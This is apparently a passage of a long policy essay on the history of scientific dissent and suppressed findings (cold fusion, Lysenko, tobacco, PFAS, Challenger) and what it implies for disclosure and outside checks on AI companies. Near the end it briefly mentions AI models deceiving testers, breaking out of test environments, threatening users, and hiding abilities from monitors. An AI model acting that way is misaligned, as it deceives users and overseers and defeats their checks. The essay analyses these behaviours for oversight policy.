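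### Did scientists reject it for good reasons?

Price's critics argue that scientists rejected cold fusion because it failed its tests. In *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015), the biologist Jerry Coyne replied to an earlier essay by Price, pointing to the repeated failures to replicate the effect and the absence of the gamma rays that fusion should produce. He also argued that scientists have an incentive to confirm cold fusion rather than dismiss it, because the first person to confirm it would win a Nobel Prize.

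A Nobel Prize is a weak incentive for a young scientist who thinks success unlikely and needs a job next year. Coyne's argument about replication is stronger, though less clear-cut than it sounds. Fleischmann and Pons published too little detail for anyone to copy their experiment exactly. They also said they saw excess heat in only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes, while a well-known negative test at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used one. If a real effect appeared in 15 per cent of electrodes, a laboratory that tested one would have an 85 per cent chance of missing it, and ten such laboratories would have about a 20 per cent chance of all missing it.

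That defence has a weakness, which Ramsey identified in his 1989 preamble. If the effect comes and goes for unknown reasons, believers can explain away any experiment that doesn't find it. Labinger and Weininger use cold fusion in *Controversy in Chemistry* to ask how anyone can prove a negative. Perhaps nobody can in a case like this, but an effect that researchers can't produce on demand after more than thirty years should lose credibility, even if no single failure refutes it.

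Price's own record is also a warning. In 2015 Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed to have a working reactor, impressed him, and he thought fraud or a large measurement error looked increasingly unlikely. Coyne, relying on the physicist Ethan Siegel, noted that Rossi had loaded and operated the device himself during a supposedly independent test. By 2019 Price conceded that Rossi had not delivered and that there was evidence of dishonesty.

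Price then applied much the same reasoning to Clean Planet, a Japanese company. He reasoned that its claims had to be true, honestly mistaken or deceptive, and in 2022 he gave a probability of at least 80 per cent that they were true. The company planned to build a prototype boiler in 2022 and start selling boilers in 2023. In January 2026 Messinger and colleagues, including Price, still described a working reactor as a future possibility.

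He also relies on the number of positive reports. But most researchers who found nothing left the field, so those who stayed and published were disproportionately people who had seen positive results. Many positive reports can accumulate this way even if no fusion occurs.

Cold fusion is probably not real, but part of Price's argument still holds. Scientists are supposed to treat a rejection as provisional, which means little if nobody can challenge it without ruining their career. Google's $10 million search found nothing, but it was worth doing because the cost was trivial compared with the possible benefit.

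Price's case against the official panels is weaker, because both recommended roughly the sort of modest, careful research that his principle of "big bang, low bar" calls for. He and his co-authors complain that the 1989 panel looked for convincing evidence that cold fusion was real, when the stakes required convincing evidence that it wasn't. That is a fair criticism of the panel's wording. The funding agencies, however, didn't have to follow either panel's advice.

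### How Lysenko won

Lysenko was an agronomist from a peasant family in Ukraine. In the late 1920s he became famous for vernalization, which means moistening and chilling seeds so that the plants develop sooner. Chilling does have this effect on winter wheat, but Lysenko also claimed that the treatment greatly increased harvests and that plants passed the change on to their offspring.

*Why Politicized Science Is Dangerous*, an appendix to Michael Crichton's 2004 thriller *State of Fear* that a blogger reposted in 2018, tells Lysenko's story. Lysenko collected questionnaires from farmers instead of running proper trials. Soviet newspapers loved the story of a clever peasant who had outdone the professors. Stalin wanted bigger harvests and liked the idea that heredity set no limits on what people could change.

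Geneticists knew that Lysenko's theory of heredity was wrong, and some said so. The best known was Nikolai Vavilov, who had built one of the world's great seed collections. The secret police arrested him in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943.

The geneticists' final defeat came at a session of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences in Moscow, which opened on 31 July 1948. The government had just appointed new members without the usual election, and Stalin had personally edited Lysenko's main speech. A few geneticists still argued back. On the last day, 7 August, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee of the Communist Party had examined his report and approved it. Three of his opponents recanted before the session closed.

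Officials then dismissed geneticists, shut laboratories and withdrew textbooks. Crichton writes that hundreds of dissenting scientists were sent to labour camps or shot. Most of the arrests and executions of biologists came before the 1948 session, and everyone there knew what had happened to Vavilov. The police often used political charges that had little to do with genetics.

Crichton also blames Lysenko for famines that killed millions, which is mostly wrong. The worst Soviet famine, in 1932 and 1933, followed the state's seizure of farms and grain, when Lysenko had little power over agriculture. His methods did waste land and labour. After the war, officials planted belts of trees in dense clusters because he believed that members of the same species don't compete, and many of the trees died. This damage is hard to separate from the general inefficiency of collective farms. The state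 officially accepted genetics again only after Nikita Khrushchev, who had also protected Lysenko, fell from power in 1964.

Stalin had decided the outcome of the 1948 session in advance, although it had the form of a scientific review. Nobody there could have stopped him, and speakers who disagreed risked their livelihoods or worse. The Party's power kept the judgement in place for another 16 years, long after evidence elsewhere had made it absurd.

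Officials planned a similar session on physics for 1949 but cancelled it, reportedly because the bomb project depended on the theories that the session would have condemned. A false theory of farming could survive for decades because a bad harvest could be blamed on the weather or the farmers, whereas a bomb test has a clear result. Claims about existential risk are even harder to check than claims about farming, so an official doctrine about them is unusually dangerous, whether the doctrine is that a technology is safe or that it is deadly.

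### Crichton against consensus

In *Aliens Cause Global Warming*, a lecture at Caltech, Crichton (2003) tried to discredit the use of scientific consensus to justify regulation. He argued that "consensus is the business of politics", whereas science needs only one investigator who is right and whose results others can check. He listed cases in which the majority had been wrong, then accused scientists of invoking consensus on nuclear winter, second-hand smoke and climate change because their evidence was weak. In the appendix he compared belief in global warming with Lysenko's rise and with eugenics, but said he wasn't calling warming and eugenics the same.

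Eugenics is his best example. In the early twentieth century, prominent scientists, universities and foundations supported the idea that "unfit" people were having too many children. By his count, 29 American states passed laws allowing sterilisation. He stresses that terms like "feeble-minded" had no firm definition, and that German scientists adapted their work to Nazi policy without being ordered to. Some geneticists objected, but too few and too late to stop these policies. A panel of leading biologists in 1920 might well have endorsed eugenics, presenting a value judgement about whose lives were worth having as a finding about heredity.

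The Lysenko comparison is much weaker, because Lysenko was the outsider and the consensus of the world's geneticists was against him. By Crichton's own account, he took up an old theory "at a time when the rest of the world" was accepting modern genetics. A Soviet government that had followed the consensus would have kept Vavilov and ignored Lysenko. The story is a good argument against letting rulers choose between scientists, but not against listening to what most scientists think.

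Crichton also admires Alfred Wegener, who proposed in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart. According to Crichton, most scientists sneered for fifty years at what any schoolchild can see on a map. In another speech, *The Case for Skepticism on Global Warming*, he recalled that when he asked a teacher about the matching coastlines, the teacher wrongly told him the fit was an accident.

The teacher was wrong, but geologists had good reasons to doubt Wegener. He suggested that forces from the Earth's rotation and the tides moved the continents, and physicists showed that these were far too weak. He also thought Greenland was moving by metres a year, when the real rate is a few centimetres at most. Some geologists supported him anyway, and they were not arrested for it. In the 1950s and 1960s, magnetic measurements and surveys of the sea floor supplied the missing evidence, and most of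 the profession changed its mind within about a decade. The fifty-year delay did little harm because the continents weren't a threat to anyone, but the same delay over a real danger could be fatal.

Critics attacked both Crichton's facts and his idea of science. *Bad Fiction, Worse Science*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, called his novel's picture of climate research one-sided and full of errors. Skeptical Science's *Crichton's 'Aliens Cause Global Warming'* objected that he never defined consensus and relied on a largely incorrect view of how science works. A reader commenting on RealClimate's *Michael Crichton’s State of Confusion II* (2004) complained that the lecture also got continental drift wrong.

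His argument also fails as advice to regulators. An official who has to decide about a chemical this year can't wait to find out which lone investigator will turn out to be right. Most competent people can be wrong, but their conclusion is usually the best evidence an outsider can get.

The dispute over second-hand smoke shows the danger of Crichton's alternative. He called the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1993 finding that the smoke causes lung cancer "openly fraudulent science". He had a point about method, because the agency had loosened its usual statistical test from 95 to 90 per cent confidence. He also cited a judge's 1998 ruling against the agency, but an appeals court had thrown out that ruling on procedural grounds a month before the lecture. In 2006 the US Surgeon General reviewed a much larger body of evidence and reached the same conclusion as the agency. The climate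 has also kept warming, broadly as the models he mocked had projected.

Crichton's one constructive proposal was a research institute that would pool money from government, industry and charities, so that scientists wouldn't know who was paying them. It would fund several teams on each question and have them check each other's results. The idea is good but hard to reconcile with the rest of his lecture, because if several independent teams checked a result and agreed, most people would call that a consensus.

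### The outsiders nobody remembers

Crichton's list of consensus errors includes doctors who ignored evidence that childbed fever was contagious and experts who insisted that pellagra, a disease caused by poor diet, was an infection. Price mentions Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that bacteria cause stomach ulcers. The dissenters in these cases were right, which is why people still tell their stories. Price admits that far more fringe ideas never proved right. *Why Evolution Is True* puts the ratio of cranks to real Galileos at "a gazillion" to one.

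The famous cases can be misleading, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose experts reject 1,000 warnings from outsiders, of which 10 are true, and historians later write about 8 of the true ones and 2 of the false ones. Someone who read only those histories would conclude that 80 per cent of rejected warnings were true, when the real figure is 1 per cent.

It might still make sense to check all 1,000. Suppose a test costs $1 million, detects a true warning 80 per cent of the time, and wrongly supports a false one 5 per cent of the time. A second, independent team then repeats every positive test.

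| | True warnings | False warnings | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 990 | 1% |
| Positive in the first test | 8 | about 50 | about 14% |
| Positive again in the second test | about 6.4 | about 2.5 | about 72% |

A warning is still probably false after one positive test. For the same reason, a few encouraging cold-fusion papers justified further tests but little confidence that cold fusion was real.

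All this testing costs about $1.06 billion. If each true warning concerns a danger that would kill 100,000 people, and finding it in time prevents those deaths, the testing saves about 640,000 lives at roughly $1,700 each. If each danger would kill only 10 people, it saves 64 lives at over $16 million each, and the money probably has better uses. The warnings are equally likely to be false in both cases, and every one starts well below Price's 5 per cent, so a fixed bar is too crude. The bar should depend on the stakes and the cost of a test.

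The example also assumes that a single test can confirm a warning, which isn't true of the one about mirror bacteria.

### Dissent, replication and doctrine

Lysenko's victory is the strongest case for protecting dissent. Scientists who contradict an official finding need to keep their jobs and their freedom, and an academy needs to elect its own members. Cold fusion supports a milder protection, because its researchers were free to speak but had trouble getting anyone to listen. Ramsey got his doubts into print only by threatening to resign. A panel could make such threats unnecessary by routinely publishing minority opinions, as the American biosecurity board did with its split vote on bird flu. This would give dissenters a hearing but would not entitle them to grants or agreement.

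The cold fusion case is also an argument for funding replication early. In 1989 a funder could have asked Fleischmann and Pons to agree on a full recipe, then paid several teams with no stake in the result to follow it on enough electrodes to detect an occasional effect. The teams would have promised to publish whatever they found, and the funder would have stated in advance what result would end the programme. This might have cost a few million dollars and prevented decades of argument. ARPA-E tried something similar more than thirty years later.

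A government has to act on some working judgement about what is dangerous, but it can ban an experiment without declaring the science settled. The Soviet case shows why it should not make agreement with an official doctrine a condition of employment or funding. Nor should it announce a certainty that its own experts don't have, as the White House does on a page that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin of Covid-19. American scientists can still publish evidence against the official view, which Vavilov's colleagues could not do after August 1948.

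## Findings hidden or overruled: tobacco, forever chemicals and Challenger

Companies and government agencies can suppress findings without arresting anyone. Cigarette and chemical companies withheld evidence about their products for decades, and managers overruled engineers who tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. People who want more oversight of AI often cite these cases, because AI companies also know more than outsiders about what they are building.

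### The cigarette companies

Two American surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, and larger studies supported the link from 1950. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1954 American Cancer Society study that found a death rate 52 per cent higher among smokers.

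In December 1953 the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) recounts that they chose to ask for more evidence rather than attack the findings directly. John W. Hill, the head of a public relations firm, persuaded them that funding science would serve them better than shunning it. In January 1954 they announced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, in newspaper advertisements, promising to help find the truth. According to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the committee gave a senior scientific post to Robert Hockett, who had done similar work for the sugar industry.

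Much of the research the council paid for was respectable, but little of it examined whether cigarettes cause cancer. The companies could truthfully say that they were funding science, and then misleadingly claim that the question was still open.

The tobacco companies were franker in private. One executive wrote in an internal memo that "doubt is our product". In 1953 a chemist at R.J. Reynolds reviewed the published studies and concluded that they tended to confirm the link with lung cancer, but in the advertisements of January 1954 the companies told readers there was no proof of one. In 1963 a lawyer at Brown & Williamson wrote that nicotine is addictive, but in 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore to Congress that they didn't believe it was.

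The US Surgeon General linked smoking to cancer in 1964. Two years later the government required cigarette packs to carry a one-line warning that smoking "may be hazardous". Bommasani and colleagues describe how tobacco companies lobbied against anything stronger, including a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on each pack.

Official scientific bodies also sought the tobacco companies' input. The National Cancer Institute invited them to help plan its search for a safer cigarette, assuming that they wanted one and had expertise it lacked. Decades later, an Institute of Medicine committee asked them for information because it wanted to hear from everyone involved. The companies had lawyers and consultants prepare their response and were satisfied with the resulting report, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned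 Institute*. An AI panel faces the same difficulty because it needs the developers' knowledge.

Tobacco lawyers tried to stop damaging documents from being written. *INDRA* (2026), which describes a tool for searching industry archives, says the industry's attorneys organised seminars on "caution in writing". But in the mid-1990s a leak from a law firm gave researchers thousands of pages, and lawsuits by American states brought out millions more. In 1998 the largest companies settled with the states for an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years. The settlement also dissolved the research council. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* records that a federal judge barred the companies from re-creating it in 2006.

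The documents showed what the companies had known. Independent doctors had already established that smoking causes cancer. They did not need the companies' permission, because they could count sick smokers themselves.

### PFAS

Outsiders had much less information about PFAS, a family of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers put in waterproof clothing, food packaging and firefighting foam. People call them "forever chemicals" because they hardly break down.

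- Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont noticed that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers, according to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*
- By 1970, DuPont and another manufacturer, 3M, knew that C8, a PFAS used to make Teflon, was "highly toxic" when inhaled. *The Devil they Knew* found this in their internal documents.
- In the 1970s, 3M researchers found PFAS in fish, as *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* notes.
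- In 1981, DuPont moved women of childbearing age away from C8. It learned that year that some pregnant workers had miscarried and that others had babies with defects already seen in animals.
- In 1994, DuPont's internal reports recommended looking into less toxic replacements.
- In 2002, 3M stopped making a related chemical, PFOS. The US Environmental Protection Agency drafted a risk assessment of C8 in 2005, according to *Emerging toxicological awareness of per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances*.

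A company can reasonably want to repeat a finding of enlarged livers in rats before announcing it, because the finding doesn't prove that the chemical harms people. That excuse was no longer valid by 1981, when DuPont took the evidence seriously enough to move its own workers. Yet *The Devil they Knew* found that birth defects from PFAS didn't appear in the medical literature until more than thirty years after the industry knew of them.

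The PFAS case is a better argument for compulsory disclosure than the tobacco case. Independent scientists published very little about these chemicals between 1961 and 1991, and manufacturers kept their own evidence to themselves, so regulators had hardly any.

### Challenger

The evidence was inside NASA, and some of the people who had it tried hard to get others to act on it. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were meant to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold and seals more slowly.

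Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had worried about this for months. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, warned in a July 1985 memo that a failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". On the night before the launch, forecasters expected temperatures below freezing. The engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 12°C, the temperature of the coldest flight so far, on which gas had leaked past a seal.

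NASA officials objected strongly, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. Thiokol's managers left the call to confer, and one of them told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers then approved the launch without asking the engineers to vote. Boisjoly later testified that NASA normally expected engineers to prove a launch was safe, but that night had expected them to prove it was unsafe. The NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument.

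The engineers were right, but they hadn't presented their evidence well. They concentrated on flights with damaged seals, which included some warm ones, so the effect of temperature looked unclear. The presidential commission that investigated the disaster also looked at flights with undamaged seals. Of the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA had recovered, all four colder than about 18°C had damaged seals, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, all four cold flights would be among the seven with damaged seals only about once in 250 times.

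Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, also asked people at NASA how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said about 1 in 100, and management said 1 in 100,000. At management's figure, NASA could have expected to lose only one shuttle in more than 270 years of daily launches. The shuttles flew 135 missions before they retired in 2011, and two ended in the loss of the shuttle.

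| Chance of disaster per flight | Expected disasters in 135 flights | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 1.35 | 39% |
| 1 in 100,000 (management) | 0.00135 | About one in a million |

NASA made changes after each disaster, so the risk wasn't the same on every flight, but the record leaves little doubt about whose estimate was closer. Feynman got his account into the commission's report only as an appendix, after threatening to take his name off the report. Norman Ramsey similarly had to threaten to resign from the cold fusion panel.

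*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) uses Challenger to show that a run of successes can create false confidence. Managers did become overconfident, treating each safe return with damaged seals as a sign that the damage was tolerable. But the paper says that nine successful launches led engineers to neglect warnings, when Thiokol's engineers were the ones giving them. Telling engineers to be more careful would therefore have changed nothing that night, but a direct line from Boisjoly to the officials who approved the launch might have.

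The managers changed the engineers' advice, so NASA's leaders received a risk decision that looked like a technical assessment. The managers could instead have passed on the advice and taken responsibility for rejecting it, which would have been a risk decision too, and probably a bad one. In a 1983 report known as the Red Book, the National Academy of Sciences had told federal agencies to keep technical assessments separate from risk decisions. *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* describes a recent lapse, a May 2025 presidential order telling the nuclear regulator to reconsider its assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. The order cited no supporting evidence and was part of a plan to build more reactors.

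### What people want AI companies to do

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked for the report by Bommasani and colleagues in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on AI safety. They conclude from the history of tobacco that disclosure is necessary but not sufficient, because companies can mislead the public even when good evidence is available. They therefore recommend a policy of "trust but verify", under which companies would publish more about their safety practices and testing, and outsiders would check what they publish.

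Many AI companies' terms of service forbid some kinds of safety research, so an outside researcher who finds a flaw could lose access or face legal action. Bommasani and colleagues want a "safe harbor" that protects people who test models in good faith. They also point out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal acts, and releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may not be illegal. In September 2025, three months after their report came out, California enacted SB 53, which protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers.

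Casper and colleagues are more suspicious of the companies. They describe a "deny and delay playbook" that industries have used over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies fund doubtful science, then say that nobody should act until the evidence is better. They quote three unattributed passages that argue for waiting for evidence and invite readers to guess the subject of each. One is from a cancer doctor discussing tobacco in 1965, another from someone disputing climate action in 1990, and the third from members of Congress opposing an AI bill in 2024.

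The resemblance is striking but proves little about motives, because an honest sceptic would use the same words. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, seems to have sincerely doubted that smoking caused cancer, although he also took fees from the tobacco industry.

In their better argument, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do with an AI system, from process rules, which govern how the developer works, such as requirements to register a model or report accidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce evidence.

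This suggests judging people who call for more research by whether they also support rules that would make companies produce it. The tobacco companies would have passed a lax version of that test by pointing to their research council, so the research also has to address the disputed question, and someone outside the company has to be able to check and publish it.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 such goals. Most concern documents, because companies otherwise have a reason not to write dangers down. They quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court, the same worry that led to the tobacco seminars. They argue that keeping quiet would no longer protect careless developers if every developer had to keep records and courts could compare them. They answer the objection about paperwork by noting that the leading developers have already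 promised to take some of these steps. That answer works for OpenAI and Anthropic but less well for a small company.

In 2025 Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, sorted the ways a company can keep risks from view into four types, using tobacco, drug and chemical companies as precedents:

1. It can influence what research people do, and how.
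2. It can control who sees the results, inside and outside the company.
3. It can affect how far people trust the evidence.
4. It can avoid acknowledging a risk at all.

The tobacco council did the first, DuPont's handling of C8 is an example of the second, and "doubt is our product" describes the third. The fourth, never running the test, is the hardest to detect because there is no result to leak. Ezell and Bucknall therefore include compulsory experiments among their seven groups of remedies, which neither of the other two works emphasises.

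| | Disclosure | Outside checks | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Publish safety practices and tests, and report harm after release | Legal protection for independent testers | Consider covering more than illegal acts |
| Casper and colleagues | Document risks, with full versions for regulators | Compulsory independent assessment | Ban retaliation and offer incentives |
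| Ezell and Bucknall | Limit companies' confidentiality | Move assessments outside the company | Protect people who report risks |

The people making these recommendations have interests too. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the 17 people who wrote an earlier article on evidence-based AI policy did not disclose their ties to companies. One of the five was Fei-Fei Li, a co-founder of the AI company World Labs, who later co-led the California report. Its list of contributors gives only her post at Stanford. The report asks companies to disclose more, so it hardly reads as a defence of the industry, but a report about transparency should have listed World Labs too.

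### Where the comparison fails

Doctors in 1954 could compare death rates among smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can do this for extinction, because it would have no victims until it had killed everyone. An AI company therefore has no statistic like the 52 per cent to hide, but it could be hiding evidence about the steps that might lead to disaster, such as how often its models deceive testers or break out of their test environments.

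Bommasani and colleagues offer fossil fuels as a closer parallel, because oil companies predicted harm before anyone could measure most of it. By one later count, 63 to 83 per cent of the warming projections by ExxonMobil's scientists proved accurate, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. But those scientists worked from well-understood physics, and people predicting extinction from AI have no equivalent to work from.

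An AI executive who hid evidence of an existential risk would also be risking his own life and his family's. Tobacco executives, by contrast, could avoid most of the harm by not smoking, and Thiokol's managers weren't on the shuttle. Sharing the danger weakens an executive's motive to hide the evidence but doesn't remove it, because he may think the danger is small or expect a competitor to go ahead anyway.

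*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer finds that none fits AI as a whole, and that the best precedent depends on how AI develops. Nuclear controls are a useful model if dangerous AI needs expensive equipment that inspectors can find, but the history of genetic engineering may be more helpful if anyone can build it cheaply.

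Tobacco isn't among the four, but the same method works for it. The tobacco case resembles AI because companies with a large financial interest hold much of the evidence. One difference, which Bommasani and colleagues concede, is that smokers can quit, whereas people can't opt out of AI's effects on society. They also say they don't assume AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives. The tobacco case is therefore a good reason to check companies' safety claims, but it isn't evidence that AI is deadly.

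### Executives who warn about their own products

Cigarette makers denied that their product was dangerous, while the heads of several AI companies have said that theirs might end humanity. Kayser-Bril, who writes for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, considers these warnings a new strategy with the same purpose. Like the critics of 2023, he thinks that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and also that it implies only the companies can control what they have made. He notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium in March 2023 but that none of them stopped work. That September the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction, then praised the voluntary rules that American companies had helped to design. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, mentions a similar reading but calls it cynical.

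The timing suited the companies, but that doesn't show they planned it. Kayser-Bril himself doubts there was any secret meeting like the one at the Plaza. Scientists with no AI product to sell have given the same warnings, some before these companies existed.

His suspicion of voluntary rules has better support. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document shows that tobacco companies knew their voluntary agreements didn't work and promoted them partly to prevent binding laws. Nobody has produced such a document about the White House accord on AI, but the tobacco precedent is a reason to judge the accord by what the auditors are allowed to do.

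A company can also warn the public while keeping secrets. Saying that some future AI might kill everyone does a company little harm and may even attract investors, whereas admitting that this year's model failed a particular test could reduce sales or lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a public warning about extinction in May 2023. A year later, journalists revealed that the company had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those agreements. The agreements would have discouraged a former employee from reporting a dangerous finding, though they don't prove that anyone had one to hide.

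Other documented cases are milder. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause, according to Casper and colleagues. Hiscott cites reports that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking, which made the released version look better than it was. But unlike the tobacco companies, which hid damaging findings, OpenAI published its own finding that its monitors might fail to catch a model that was hiding its abilities.

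No known public document shows an AI company concealing evidence of an existential risk, but in 1960 nobody outside the tobacco companies could have produced their memos either. Those memos came out about forty years later, mostly through lawsuits by sick smokers and state governments. Evidence of an existential risk would have to come out before the disaster, because nobody would be left to sue afterwards.
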